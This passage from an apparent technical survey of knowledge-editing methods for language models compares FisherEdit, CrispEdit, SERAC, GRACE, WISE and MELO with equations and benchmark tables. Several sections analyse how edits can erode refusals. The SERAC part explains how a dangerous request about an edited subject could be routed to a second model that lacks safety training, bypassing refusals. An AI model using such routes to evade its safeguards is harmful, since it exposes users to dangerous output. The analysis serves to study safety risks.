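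The difference was larger on RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether an edit preserves other facts about the edited subject. On Olmo, specificity was 42.3% with FisherEdit and 33.4% with AlphaEdit. In one example, the edit changed the occupation of Sharifah Mazlina, a Malaysian explorer, to music professor. The model edited with FisherEdit still gave Malaysia as her country of citizenship, while the one edited with AlphaEdit answered Iran.

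FisherEdit also kept Llama's performance stable on six general tests, which covered coding, science questions, commonsense reasoning and following instructions. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, rose from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000, a smaller increase than with AlphaEdit. FisherEdit's preparation took about 18 minutes, compared with nearly 11 hours for AlphaEdit's Wikipedia statistics.

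### CrispEdit: moving only where predictions are stable

CrispEdit, by Ikram and colleagues, starts from a limit on how much worse the model may perform on a sample of ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues had thought this constraint required too much computation. CrispEdit approximates it with a curvature matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which equals the Fisher matrix for standard language models. In high-curvature directions, a small weight change greatly alters the model's predictions. CrispEdit fine-tunes the model on the new facts and removes the high-curvature part of every training step.

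With the two weights from the earlier example, CrispEdit would block any change to the first weight and choose $(0,1)$, with a penalty of 0.5. This is almost the same as FisherEdit's solution. The methods differ when an edit needs to change the sensitive weight, since FisherEdit allows the change with a large penalty and CrispEdit forbids it.

CrispEdit doesn't reduce the matrix to its diagonal. It uses an approximation called K-FAC, which describes the curvature of a layer with two much smaller matrices,

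$$A=\mathbb E[kk^\top]\qquad\text{and}\qquad S=\mathbb E[gg^\top].$$

$A$ is the key covariance, which MEMIT and AlphaEdit also use. $S$ is the corresponding average for $g$, the gradient of the model's log probabilities with respect to the layer's output. Each eigenvector of $A$ is an input direction, and its eigenvalue $\alpha_j$ measures how strongly ordinary text activates it. Each eigenvector of $S$ is an output direction, and its eigenvalue $s_i$ measures how strongly the predictions depend on it. The curvature for a pair of directions is the product $s_i\alpha_j$.

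If $Q$ is the gradient for an edit, CrispEdit replaces it with

$$Q_{\text{proj}}=U_S\left[(U_S^\top QU_A)\odot M\right]U_A^\top.$$

The columns of $U_S$ and $U_A$ are the eigenvectors, and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The entry $M_{ij}$ is 1 if $s_i\alpha_j$ is below a cutoff and 0 otherwise. The editor expresses the gradient in pairs of directions, deletes the sensitive pairs, and converts the result back. An edit can use an input direction that is common in ordinary text if the resulting change in output barely affects the predictions.

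Kwon and colleagues prove that this kind of output weighting cannot affect an edit when the layer must return a fixed target value. Their proof does not cover CrispEdit, which sets no such target, so training can choose among all the layer outputs that produce the new answer. FisherEdit does have a fixed target, but the proof does not cover it either, because its penalties vary from weight to weight in a way that no pair of input and output weightings can reproduce.

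#### Is AlphaEdit too strict or too loose?

Ikram and colleagues prove that their method, CrispEdit, allows every edit that AlphaEdit allows, and others. If $\Delta K_0=0$, the layer's outputs for the sample stay the same, so the predictions do too, and $\Delta$ has zero curvature. The reverse is not true, because a change may alter the layer's outputs without affecting the predictions.

In *FisherEdit*'s ablations, by contrast, AlphaEdit's projector had almost no effect. Both findings can be right, because the proof concerns the exact null space and the ablations concern the one AlphaEdit uses in practice. The exact null space usually permits no edits, and AlphaEdit's cutoff enlarges it until very little remains blocked. Ikram and colleagues describe this larger space as a loose approximation that improves the edits but weakens the model's general abilities. It can include directions that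 CrispEdit would block, because they strongly affect the predictions even though ordinary text uses them only slightly.

A small experiment supports the choice of curvature over keys. Ikram and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, then retrained it on pictures of clothing, using several projections to preserve its ability to read digits. Projections based on curvature, including K-FAC, preserved more of that ability for a given accuracy on clothing than one based on the layers' inputs. The training method was otherwise the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of the constraint better than the language-model experiments do, although classifying images is very different from editing facts in a chat model.

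#### Truthfulness and instruction following

Ikram and colleagues applied 3,000 edits from each of three datasets to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The third dataset, WikiBigEdit, contains facts from Wikidata. The researchers tested the edited models on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions such as a word limit, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model favors true answers over common misconceptions. Each cell in the table gives the IFEval score followed by the TruthfulQA score. The unedited model scored 69.3 and 50.7.

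| Editor | zsRE | CounterFact | WikiBigEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.0 / 51.3 | 18.6 / 49.6 | 13.6 / 52.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 47.7 / 46.3 | 32.9 / 41.5 | 61.6 / 50.2 |
| CrispEdit | 67.9 / 50.5 | 67.5 / 49.5 | 70.5 / 51.8 |

CrispEdit left instruction following almost unchanged, while AlphaEdit reduced it on all three datasets. This result is relevant to protecting dispositions because instruction following is a tendency that appears across many prompts, and chat models learn it largely in the same later stage of training where they learn to refuse.

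The TruthfulQA scores are much weaker evidence. After the zsRE edits, the model edited with MEMIT scored zero on the instruction-following and math tests, yet its TruthfulQA score was slightly higher than before editing. TruthfulQA is multiple-choice, and a model that has stopped working can evidently score about 50 on it. CrispEdit's steady scores are consistent with preserved truthfulness but don't demonstrate it. Ikram and colleagues also used only 200 questions per test, so differences of a few points could easily be noise.

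CrispEdit did less well on a smaller model. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it lowered the IFEval score from 48.3 to between 32.8 and 40.5, depending on the dataset. AlphaEdit lowered the score to about 13.

The projection itself seems to provide much of the protection. Ikram and colleagues varied the number of Wikipedia samples used to estimate the curvature, using edits from zsRE. Increasing the number from 10 to 50 raised Llama's score from 48.8 to 68.3 on IFEval and from 57.5 to 74.0 on math, and larger samples brought little further improvement. The MMLU score stayed at about 69 throughout, so testing only general knowledge would have missed the damage.

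#### The cost to edits and neighboring facts

The success of CrispEdit's edits depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. Ikram and colleagues had the edited models generate their own answers, which another model graded. When the prompt began with a request to answer the question, CrispEdit succeeded on 77.0% of the WikiBigEdit facts and AlphaEdit on 72.9%. When the prompt contained only the question, CrispEdit's success rate fell to 28.4%, while AlphaEdit's was 73.9%. A version of CrispEdit for sequential editing, which adds the curvature of earlier edits to its constraint, reached 40.8%.

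Both editors also damaged neighboring facts. On CounterFact, specificity fell from 89.4% to 69.1% with AlphaEdit and to 55.2% with CrispEdit. CrispEdit therefore did worse than AlphaEdit at preserving facts close to the edits, even though it best preserved instruction following and arithmetic. Ranking the two by specificity would put them in the wrong order for anyone mainly concerned with the model's general behavior.

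### Whose predictions count

Both editors still need a sample of text. The derivation averages the Fisher matrix over a set of prompts, so a weight counts as important only if it affects the predictions for those prompts. FisherEdit computes its importance scores from 1,000 MMLU questions, and CrispEdit computes its curvature from Wikipedia. FisherEdit would therefore put little penalty on changing a weight that matters for refusing dangerous requests but not for answering exam questions.

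In the two-weight example, suppose that the matrix for exam questions is $\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$ and the one for dangerous requests is $\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$. The change that FisherEdit chooses, $(0.01,0.99)$, has a penalty of about 0.5 on exam questions and 49 on dangerous requests. The uniform change would have a penalty of 12.6 on each. Adding the two matrices before editing would make both weights equally important, which would restore the uniform solution. A real layer has tens of millions of weights, so an editor that used both matrices could probably find many weights that are unimportant for both kinds of prompt.

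CrispEdit's results suggest that the problem may be less severe in practice. Llama could still follow instructions after editing even though the Wikipedia sample contained few if any, which suggests that Wikipedia text and instructions depend on many of the same directions. The losses on the smaller Qwen model show that this overlap is not reliable, and refusals may depend on entirely different directions.

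Testing this would require little data. FisherEdit kept most of its benefit when its importance scores were estimated from only 50 questions, and the FisherEdit team suggests using worked solutions to math and logic problems to protect reasoning. The same procedure could take dangerous requests paired with refusals as input. Neither team tried this or measured refusals after editing. Ikram and colleagues mention safety only as a future application, in which CrispEdit would remove harmful behavior from a model.

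## SERAC: storing edits outside the model

The editors covered so far change weights that the model uses for every prompt, so each needs a constraint to limit side effects. SERAC (Semi-Parametric Editing with a Retrieval-Augmented Counterfactual Model; Mitchell et al., 2022) leaves the original model, or base model, unchanged. It stores edits in a separate list and checks whether one of them applies to each input. Researchers call such systems memory-based editors.

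### The three parts

The edit memory stores each edit as text, usually a question with its new answer, and needs about 3 KB per edit. The scope classifier compares a stored edit $z$ with a new input $x$ and returns the probability $g(z,x)$ that $x$ is in the edit's scope. The counterfactual model is a second language model, often much smaller than the base model. It takes the edit and the input and predicts the answer $h(z,x)$ that would be right if the edit were true.

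For each input, the classifier scores every edit in memory. If $z^*$ is the edit with the highest score, the output is

$$f(x)=\begin{cases} f_{\text{base}}(x) & \text{if } g(z^*,x)<0.5,\\ h(z^*,x) & \text{if } g(z^*,x)\ge 0.5.\end{cases}$$

The order of the edits makes no difference, and deleting one from the memory removes its effect completely.

Mitchell and colleagues train the classifier and the counterfactual model separately, before any editing, on example edits that come with inputs in and out of scope. The classifier minimizes

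$$-\log g(z,x_{\text{in}})-\log\big(1-g(z,x_{\text{out}})\big),$$

and the counterfactual model minimizes $-\log p_h(y_{\text{in}}\mid z,x_{\text{in}})$, where $y_{\text{in}}$ is the correct answer after the edit. The counterfactual model never sees an out-of-scope input during training. When Mitchell and colleagues gave it such questions anyway, it answered 12% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones correctly, so a question that reaches it by mistake will usually get a wrong answer.

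The classifier has two versions. The faster one turns the edit and the input into vectors and sets $g$ to $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between them. A score of 0.5 corresponds to $d^2=\ln 2\approx0.69$, so every edit applies to inputs within the same distance of it. The slower version processes the edit and the input together, so it is better at detecting small differences in wording.

In one edit from the experiments, the USS Lawrence becomes a Gearing-class destroyer. Suppose a user asks whether it is true or false that the Lawrence was a Paulding-class destroyer, and the classifier returns 0.9. SERAC passes the question and the edit to the counterfactual model, which should infer that the answer is now "False". Another user asks what type of submarine the USS Sumner was, a question worded much like the edit but about a different ship. If the classifier returns 0.2, the base model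 answers without the edit. If it returned 0.6, the counterfactual model would receive the Lawrence edit along with the question, and might well call the Sumner a Gearing-class destroyer too.

### The 2022 experiments

Mitchell and colleagues tested SERAC on four tasks, using base models that are tiny by current standards:

- QA uses zsRE questions, with T5-large (770 million parameters) as the base model.
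- QA-hard adds questions that follow logically from the edit, such as the one about the Paulding class, and out-of-scope questions that resemble it.
- Fact-checking (FC) gives a BERT model a new piece of evidence from Wikipedia and asks it to judge related claims.
- ConvSent changes the opinion that a small chatbot expresses on a topic.

"Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale" compared SERAC with ordinary fine-tuning, MEND, ENN, a lookup cache and retrieve-and-prompt. ENN (editable neural networks) trains a model in advance so that a few gradient steps can edit it. The lookup cache returns a stored answer whenever the model's internal state is close enough to the one recorded for an edit. Retrieve-and-prompt uses SERAC's classifier and memory but adds the edit to the base model's prompt instead of passing it to a second model.

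The table gives edit success and then drawdown, which measures damage to other inputs. For the first three tasks, edit success is the share of in-scope inputs answered correctly, and drawdown is the share of out-of-scope inputs whose answer changed. Each test applied ten edits at once, except for ConvSent, which used five.

| Editor | QA | QA-hard | FC | ConvSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.572 / 0.054 | 0.321 / 0.109 | 0.601 / 0.002 | – |
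| Lookup cache | 0.944 / 0.051 | 0.515 / 0.132 | 0.565 / 0.01 | – |
| MEND | 0.823 / 0.187 | 0.478 / 0.255 | 0.598 / 0.021 | 0.494 / 2.149 |
| ENN | 0.786 / 0.354 | 0.509 / 0.453 | 0.594 / 0.042 | 0.502 / 3.546 |
| Retrieve-and-prompt | 0.487 / 0.030 | 0.278 / 0.027 | 0.627 / 0.01 | 0.506 / 0 |
| SERAC | 0.986 / 0.009 | 0.913 / 0.028 | 0.877 / 0.051 | 0.991 / 0 |

On QA, a simple cache did almost as well as SERAC, so the harder tasks are better evidence for the method. With 75 edits applied at once, SERAC's QA results barely changed, while the damage MEND and ENN did to performance on other inputs outweighed their edit success.

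SERAC had the highest drawdown of all the methods on fact-checking, where its classifier judged only 70.6% of the hard out-of-scope claims correctly. Many of these claims differ from the evidence by a single number, such as 105,000 coronavirus deaths instead of 111,000. Using the classifier that needs less compute raised drawdown to 0.247.

### ConvSent: editing an opinion

Edits in ConvSent, the source of the earlier vaccine example, change the sentiment a chatbot expresses about one topic instead of changing a fact. Each edit names only a topic and a sentiment, such as "singing in the shower" and "positive". The chatbot should then speak well of singing in the shower however the user asks about it.

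Mitchell and colleagues collected 15,989 topics. Most were names from zsRE, and the rest were phrases that GPT-3 generated, such as "ghost hunting". For each topic, a BlenderBot chatbot with 3 billion parameters wrote ten favorable and ten unfavorable responses, which a sentiment classifier then relabeled. The chatbot to be edited was a smaller BlenderBot with 90 million parameters. Training raised the probability of responses with the requested sentiment and lowered the probability of the others.

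No single response is correct, so the score for edit success uses the probabilities that the edited model gives to the collected responses. Let $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ be its average log probability per token on responses with the right and wrong sentiment, and let $\ell^+_{\text{base}}$ be the base model's value for the right ones. The score is

$$\sigma(\ell^+-\ell^-)\times\min\big(1,\,e^{\ell^+-\ell^+_{\text{base}}}\big),$$

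where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first factor rewards the right sentiment, and the second lowers the score if on-topic responses have become less likely. A model with no preference between the two sentiments scores 0.5 on the first factor, so MEND, ENN and retrieve-and-prompt did no better than chance. Retrieve-and-prompt used SERAC's classifier, which means that SERAC's score of 0.991 came from its second model.

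Drawdown on ConvSent is the KL divergence between the chatbot's predictions before and after the edit on questions about other topics. SERAC's drawdown was zero because its classifier sent all those questions to the base model. However, the other topics were not chosen to resemble the edited one, so the result doesn't show whether an edit about vaccines would also change what the chatbot tells users about flu shots or doctors.

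The edited chatbot's responses were mostly convincing. After an edit to make it dislike bananas, it said in one response that they were too sweet and in another that it was allergic to them. After an edit to make it favor vaccines, a topic absent from the editor's training data, a few responses were still ambivalent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that governments could use such edits to make companies' chatbots produce propaganda.

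SERAC did much worse on a larger model. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) tested it on Llama2-7b-chat, where its edit success on ConvSent was 62.8%, still the best of eight methods. But its fluency score was 458, while most of the others scored about 600. In the 2022 experiment, the second chatbot was the same size as the first. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, the second model is usually smaller, and the text is worse. After an edit about a statue, for example, SERAC correctly gave its material as limestone and then began to repeat the same sentence.

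### Outside the scope: the base model and false captures

If the classifier finds no relevant edit, the base model gives exactly the answer it would have given before editing, so its refusals, toxicity and demographic bias do not change on those inputs. This guarantee is much stronger than AlphaEdit's because it covers the whole output and needs no protected sample, but it depends on the classifier being right.

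Each new edit gives the classifier another chance to be wrong, because a single score of 0.5 or more is enough to divert an input. Suppose that each stored edit wrongly captures an unrelated input with probability $p$, independently of the others. With $N$ edits, the share of unrelated inputs that at least one edit captures is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

For $p=0.001$, this is 9.5% with 100 edits and 63.2% with 1,000. Keeping it at 1% with 1,000 edits would require $p$ to be about 0.00001.

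Independence is a poor assumption for real classifiers. Some inputs resemble many edits and others resemble none, so the same inputs tend to be at risk from many edits. If each edit captures 0.1% of inputs, the total captured by 1,000 edits can range from 0.1%, when they all capture the same inputs, to 100%, when none of them overlap. With complete overlap, the total stays at 0.1% however many edits the memory holds.

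The best data on this come from RECIPE, a later memory-based editor. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning*, measured how often Llama-2-7B kept its original answer to out-of-scope questions as the memory grew. On zsRE, the share was about 99.98% with both 10 and 1,000 edits. On CounterFact, whose questions are closer to the edits, it fell from 99.0% with one edit to 96.5% with 100 and 93.7% with 1,000. If the errors were independent, the drop over the first 100 edits would imply about 77% at 1,000. False captures therefore accumulated, but far more slowly than the formula predicts. (The true capture rate may be somewhat higher, since a captured question can still get its old answer.)

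RECIPE succeeds partly because it replaces the fixed threshold with one that varies with the question. It learns an extra vector, called the knowledge sentinel, and uses an edit only if the question is more similar to the edit than to the sentinel. Using a fixed threshold instead of the sentinel lowered the share of unchanged answers after 1,000 edits from 95.4% to 88.6%, averaged over three datasets.

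Other classifiers have done much worse. In the Llama2-7b-chat experiments, SERAC preserved all the answers to out-of-scope questions in a dataset of recent Wikidata facts, but only 30% of those in zsRE. The training data seem to be the cause. SERAC trained on zsRE preserved only 27% of the answers in the Wikidata set, while SERAC trained on the Wikidata set preserved 79% in zsRE.

Singh (2026) reports a similar problem with INLAY in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*. INLAY stores answers in a table and raises the probability of the stored words when an edit applies. With 400 edits to GPT-2 XL, it preserved only 57% of unrelated answers at first. If false captures were independent across edits, that would correspond to a rate of about 0.0014 per edit, close to the rate in the example above. Requiring the best-matching edit to score clearly higher than the second-best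 raised the share of preserved answers to 100%.

Singh also argues that standard benchmarks can't test the scope decision. Singh tested every action available to INLAY, including ignoring the edits, on 1,689 questions from three datasets. Ignoring the edits was never the only right choice, because every question asked for an edited answer. When Singh deleted the relevant edit for half the questions, ignoring the edits was the only action that worked on 52 of them. The criticism is right about the original questions but too broad to cover all standard benchmarks. No edit applies to CounterFact's neighborhood prompts, and in Singh's own results INLAY preserved about 83% of the answers to them on GPT-J.

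Newer systems use more elaborate methods for this decision. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (2025) first retrieves several candidate edits and then uses a second classifier to discard irrelevant ones, since retrieval alone changes too many unrelated answers. Later papers also use SERAC's design as a baseline. *MEMOIR* (2025) compares its method with DEFER, a routing method inspired by SERAC, and *Not All Is Lost* (2026) adapts SERAC's three parts to a recommender system. None of these tests measures refusals.

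### Inside the scope: a second model answers

When an edit applies, the base model's safety training has no influence on the answer. The counterfactual model may have no safety training either. For the question-answering tasks, Mitchell and colleagues used a T5-small model that they trained to answer every input and never refuse. This risk follows from SERAC's design, but no published test appears to have measured it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, list SERAC among their editors and report its speed, but their truthfulness and toxicity results don't include it.

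Refusals are probably most at risk when a dangerous request concerns an edited subject. Suppose the memory contains a correction to the year chemists discovered a nerve agent, and a user asks how to make the agent. The request is out of scope but names the same subject, which makes it hard to classify correctly. When Singh added a check to INLAY for whether a question concerns the edited relation and not just the subject, the rate of wrong activations fell only from 97% to 67%. If SERAC made the same mistake, the request would bypass the model that had learned to refuse it.

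A very small counterfactual model probably couldn't give useful instructions for doing something dangerous, so offensive or false answers are the more likely harm. A larger one might know enough to give such instructions. Using a safety-trained chat model would reduce the risk, but it might not refuse the same requests as the base model.

One test in the Llama2-7b-chat study, which is close to a test of refusal, used edits meant to make the model answer "I don't know" to questions about particular facts. ROME succeeded on 85% of these edits. SERAC succeeded on none, although it left all the unrelated answers unchanged. Its classifier may have missed the questions, or its second model may have answered them anyway.

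There is better evidence that SERAC loses the base model's style. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing on Black-box Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT as the base model and a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B as SERAC's second model. They removed the edited fact from each answer and measured how much of the remaining wording matched ChatGPT's original. On CounterFact, the overlap was about 36% for in-scope questions and 96% for out-of-scope ones. Using ChatGPT as the second model too lowered the in-scope figure to about 25%, so using the same model for both doesn't preserve its style. These figures don't measure whether the base model's safety behavior is preserved.

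Several alternatives still have the base model answer the question. Song and colleagues' own editor, postEdit, then rewrites only the part of the answer that the edit affects. This raised the overlap to about 89%. If the base model refused, the rewriter would receive the refusal and could leave it alone. RECIPE puts a short learned prompt before the question and lets the base model answer. After 1,000 edits, Llama-2 averaged 37.70 on four general tests, compared with 37.73 before editing.

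The simple retrieve-and-prompt method, which failed in 2022, now looks competitive. In Singh's tests on RippleEdits, placing the retrieved facts in the prompt gave better overall scores than INLAY, ROME and AlphaEdit on both GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B. A base model that can use an edit from its prompt doesn't need a second model to answer in its place, and its safety training still applies to the answer. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Song and colleagues tested whether models still refuse requests when an edit is active.

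## GRACE and other adapter-based editors

SERAC needs two extra models, both trained before the first edit. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2022) introduced an editor that needs neither. GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing) leaves the original weights unchanged and attaches a lookup table, called a codebook, to one layer. If an input resembles a stored edit, GRACE replaces the layer's output with a stored vector, which the later layers then process. Otherwise, it leaves the output unchanged. Components attached to a trained model in this way are called adapters. Two other adapter-based editors, MELO and WISE, store their edits in extra weight matrices instead of single vectors.

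### The codebook

Each entry in the codebook has a key $k_i$, a value $v_i$ and a radius $\epsilon_i$. The key is the vector that entered the layer when the model read the edit prompt. GRACE finds the value by gradient descent, looking for a layer output that makes the model give the new answer. For a later input, let $q$ be the vector that enters the layer, $k_i$ the nearest key and $f$ the layer's ordinary computation. The layer then returns

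$$\begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \|q-k_i\|<\epsilon_i,\\ f(q) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Like GRACE, SERAC's faster classifier applies an edit to inputs within a certain distance of it, but Mitchell and colleagues trained its vectors for that purpose. GRACE uses the model's own activations and assumes that inputs with similar meanings produce nearby vectors, so it needs only a prompt and a correct answer for each edit.

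New entries start with a radius $\epsilon_{\text{init}}$, which the user chooses. When a new edit arrives, GRACE finds the nearest existing key, at distance $d$, and does one of three things:

- If $d>\epsilon_i+\epsilon_{\text{init}}$, it adds a new entry.
- If the key is closer and the answers match, it expands the existing entry's radius to cover the new key. (The pseudocode in *Aging with GRACE* instead adds $\epsilon_{\text{init}}$ to the radius.)
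- If the key is closer and the answers differ, it adds a new entry and sets both radii to $d/2$, which splits the space between them.

Suppose keys have two components and $\epsilon_{\text{init}}=1$. The first edit, with key $(0,0)$, moves Gazi University to Glasgow, and GRACE adds an entry with radius 1. The next edit is a reworded prompt with the same answer and the key $(1.5,0)$. The distance between the two keys is less than $1+1$, so GRACE expands the Glasgow entry's radius to 1.5. A third edit, with key $(0,1.2)$, moves the Turkish Historical Society to Oslo. The answers differ, so GRACE adds an Oslo entry and gives both entries a radius of 0.6.

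The split has undone the edit for the reworded prompt. The prompt has no entry of its own, and its key is 1.5 away from the Glasgow entry, which now covers only keys within 0.6. If the Oslo edit had come before the reworded prompt, all three edits would work. GRACE's results therefore depend on the order of the edits, unlike SERAC's.

The example also shows why the radius is hard to choose. Suppose another paraphrase about Gazi University produces the key $(-0.8,0)$ and a question about the Turkish Red Crescent produces $(0,-0.5)$. With a radius of 0.6, the Glasgow entry misses the paraphrase and captures the Red Crescent question. A radius of 0.9 captures both, and a radius of 0.4 captures neither. No radius handles both prompts correctly, because the unrelated question is closer to the entry's key than the paraphrase.

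### Which token GRACE compares

Each token has its own vector, and in text generators GRACE replaces only the vector of the prompt's last token. For "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", this is the vector at "in", whereas ROME uses the vector at the end of the subject's name.

The vector at the last token depends on the whole prompt, but a text generator uses it mainly to predict the next word, so two questions with the same meaning can have quite different vectors. Encoders, which read the text in both directions, tend to represent the meaning of a whole question better. This difference matters because Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on rewordings only with T5, which has an encoder.

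### The original experiments

Hartvigsen and colleagues edited three models that are very small by current standards. T5 answered zsRE questions, BERT sorted US Supreme Court documents by topic, and GPT-2 XL received corrections to false sentences in biographies that GPT-3 had written. The table gives F1 for T5, accuracy for BERT and perplexity (lower is better) for GPT-2 XL, before and after editing.

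| Model | Edits | Entries | Editing data | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (60 million parameters) | 1,000 | 137 | 0.31 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.69 |
| BERT (110 million) | 381 | 252 | 0.55 → 0.82 | 0.99 → 0.81 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 1,392 | 1,341 | 132.7 → 7.1 | 16.0 → 15.8 |

GRACE preserved GPT-2 XL's performance on ordinary web text, while fine-tuning on the same edits raised perplexity on that text to 1,449. On BERT, however, GRACE lowered accuracy on other documents by 18 points. GRACE changes the model's behavior only for inputs within a set radius of a stored edit, so the loss must come from documents that fell within one of those radii.

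The 1,000 T5 edits were five wordings each of 200 questions, which makes the small codebook less impressive. The same experiment shows why editors should be compared with the unedited model. Defer, an editor modeled on SERAC, scored 0.72 on other data, the best of any method, and 0.31 on the edits. Both scores are identical to the unedited model's, so Defer apparently changed nothing.

In a longer test, Hartvigsen and colleagues made 3,000 edits to T5 with various initial radii and layers. A radius of 3.0 gave better answers to unseen rewordings than a radius of 0.1, but the smaller radius better preserved performance on other data. Edits at the middle layers generalized best. GRACE made the model about 1.3 times slower, and its edits did not carry over to related facts. For example, changing the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID would not update the answer about the second-to-last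 one.

### Lost paraphrases in larger models

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GRACE on zsRE with LLaMA-2-7B and compared it with MEMIT, which made all its edits in one batch, and with their own editor, WISE. Each cell in the table gives efficacy, generalization and specificity, in percent. Specificity here is the share of random questions whose answers stayed the same.

| Edits | GRACE | MEMIT | WISE |
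|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 / 36 / 100 | 84 / 81 / 99 | 98 / 92 / 100 |
| 10 | 96 / 16 / 100 | 75 / 72 / 97 | 94 / 88 / 100 |
| 100 | 96 / 15 / 100 | 76 / 68 / 85 | 90 / 81 / 100 |
| 1,000 | 93 / 8 / 100 | 69 / 65 / 62 | 77 / 72 / 100 |

After 1,000 edits, GRACE still gave the new answer to 93% of the edit prompts, but to only 8% of the paraphrases. Wang and colleagues tried initial radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500, and generalization was low with all of them. With a very large initial radius, almost every new edit overlaps an existing entry and causes a split, which sets both radii to half the distance between the keys, regardless of their starting values.

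Wang and colleagues attribute the low generalization to paraphrases that fall outside every entry's radius. This explanation fits the result for a single edit, because the unedited model already answered 36% of the zsRE questions correctly. It doesn't fully explain the 8% generalization after 1,000 edits. A paraphrase outside every radius gets the unedited model's answer, so accuracy on these paraphrases should still be about 36%. If Wang and colleagues scored both models the same way, some paraphrases probably triggered the wrong entry.

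### WISE: a second copy of one matrix

WISE copies the matrix $W$ from one MLP layer, fairly late in the model, and writes every edit into the copy, $W'$. The original matrix stays frozen. For an input with key $k$, WISE computes

$$r(k)=\|(W'-W)k\|,$$

which is how much the edits would change the layer's output. If $r(k)$ is above a threshold, the layer uses $W'$, and otherwise it uses $W$. MEMIT and AlphaEdit only try to keep this quantity small for unrelated keys, whereas WISE discards the change completely when it is below the threshold.

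This works only if edited inputs have clearly higher scores than unrelated ones. During editing, WISE therefore adds a penalty for each pair of an edit prompt $e$ and an unrelated text $u$:

$$\max(0,r_u-5)+\max(0,20-r_e)+\max(0,10-(r_e-r_u)).$$

The penalty is zero if the unrelated text scores at most 5 and the edit at least 20. If they score 12 and 18 respectively, the penalty is $7+2+4=13$. The threshold is the lowest score any edit had when WISE wrote it, so a new edit can lower the threshold but never raise it.

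Removing the penalty reduced specificity from 100% to 72% after 1,000 edits, but raised efficacy from 77% to 84% and generalization from 72% to 79%. The choice of layer also matters. In the first or last layers, the scores did not separate edits from other inputs, and specificity fell as low as 10%.

WISE correctly answers most of the paraphrases that GRACE misses, but its edits are less reliable. They all share one matrix and can interfere with each other. To reduce this interference, WISE trains groups of edits on different random fifths of the matrix and then merges the results. Even so, its efficacy fell from 98% after one edit to 77% after 1,000, while GRACE's was still 93%. Some of the failed answers were garbled. For example, after an edit naming Lockheed Shipbuilding as the builder of a ship, the model answered "Leez Shipbuilding".

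The perfect specificity scores also come from random questions, which are an easy test. When Wang and colleagues edited Mistral-7B with 600 corrections to biographies, GRACE's specificity was 100% and WISE's was 93%. But WISE learned the corrected text better, with a perplexity of 5.2 compared with GRACE's 9.6.

### MELO: a small adapter for each batch

*MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines GRACE's radii with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method for fine-tuning large models. LoRA leaves $W$ frozen and adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, which together have far fewer entries to train than $W$. MELO gives each batch of edits its own small block of $B$ and $A$, so training a new batch cannot overwrite an old one.

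To choose a block, MELO groups the edits' keys into clusters, each with a center and a radius. It adds, expands and shrinks clusters by rules much like GRACE's. If an input falls inside the nearest cluster, MELO loads the block that belongs to the closest key in that cluster. Otherwise, MELO adds zero to $W$, so the model behaves exactly as it did before editing.

Yu and colleagues tested MELO on the same three tasks as the original GRACE experiments. On BERT, MELO scored 0.92 on the edits and 0.96 on other documents, compared with 0.82 and 0.81 for GRACE. On T5, both editors handled rewordings well, with F1 scores of 0.97 for MELO and 0.94 for GRACE. On GPT-2 XL, MELO reduced perplexity on the corrected sentences to 1.04, compared with 7.14 for GRACE, but its perplexity on ordinary web text was slightly worse, at 17.5 compared with 15.8.

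GRACE scored 0.94 on T5 but only 8% on LLaMA-2-7B. Like GRACE, MELO looks up edits by the model's last hidden state, and Yu and colleagues did not test rewordings on GPT-2 XL, their only pure text generator. MELO's good generalization on T5 may therefore not carry over to current chat models.

MELO has the same difficulty with radii. Yu and colleagues found that larger radii produced fewer clusters but more conflicts between edits, which caused more edits to be forgotten. They recommend an initial radius of 75 for T5, while Hartvigsen and colleagues used 0.5. A suitable radius evidently depends on the details of the editor as well as on the model.

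### A 2026 comparison

*FisherEdit* includes GRACE and WISE among its baselines on three newer chat models. The table gives the percentages for efficacy, generalization and specificity after 975 CounterFact edits.

| Model | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 21.8 / 26.2 / 78.1 | 43.6 / 42.3 / 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.2 / 41.9 / 64.6 | 44.2 / 45.2 / 61.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 39.2 / 42.0 / 64.1 | 39.3 / 42.1 / 63.8 |

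A small radius could explain why GRACE on Llama leaves neighboring facts mostly intact and misses most paraphrases, but not its efficacy of 22%. An edit prompt is at distance zero from its own key, so it should trigger its entry however small the radius is.

More likely, most of the edits never took effect. *FisherEdit* doesn't give scores for the unedited models, but CounterFact's design allows a rough check. Neighborhood prompts share the edit's relation and true answer, so an unedited model that prefers the false answer on 22% of the edit prompts should also prefer it on about 22% of the neighborhood prompts. Its specificity would then be about 78%. An unedited model's efficacy and specificity should therefore add up to about 100. For the three unedited models that Fang and colleagues tested, the sums were between 97 and 101. In the table, GRACE's sums are between 100 and 103, and WISE's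 are between 103 and 106. AlphaEdit's sum on Llama is 173.

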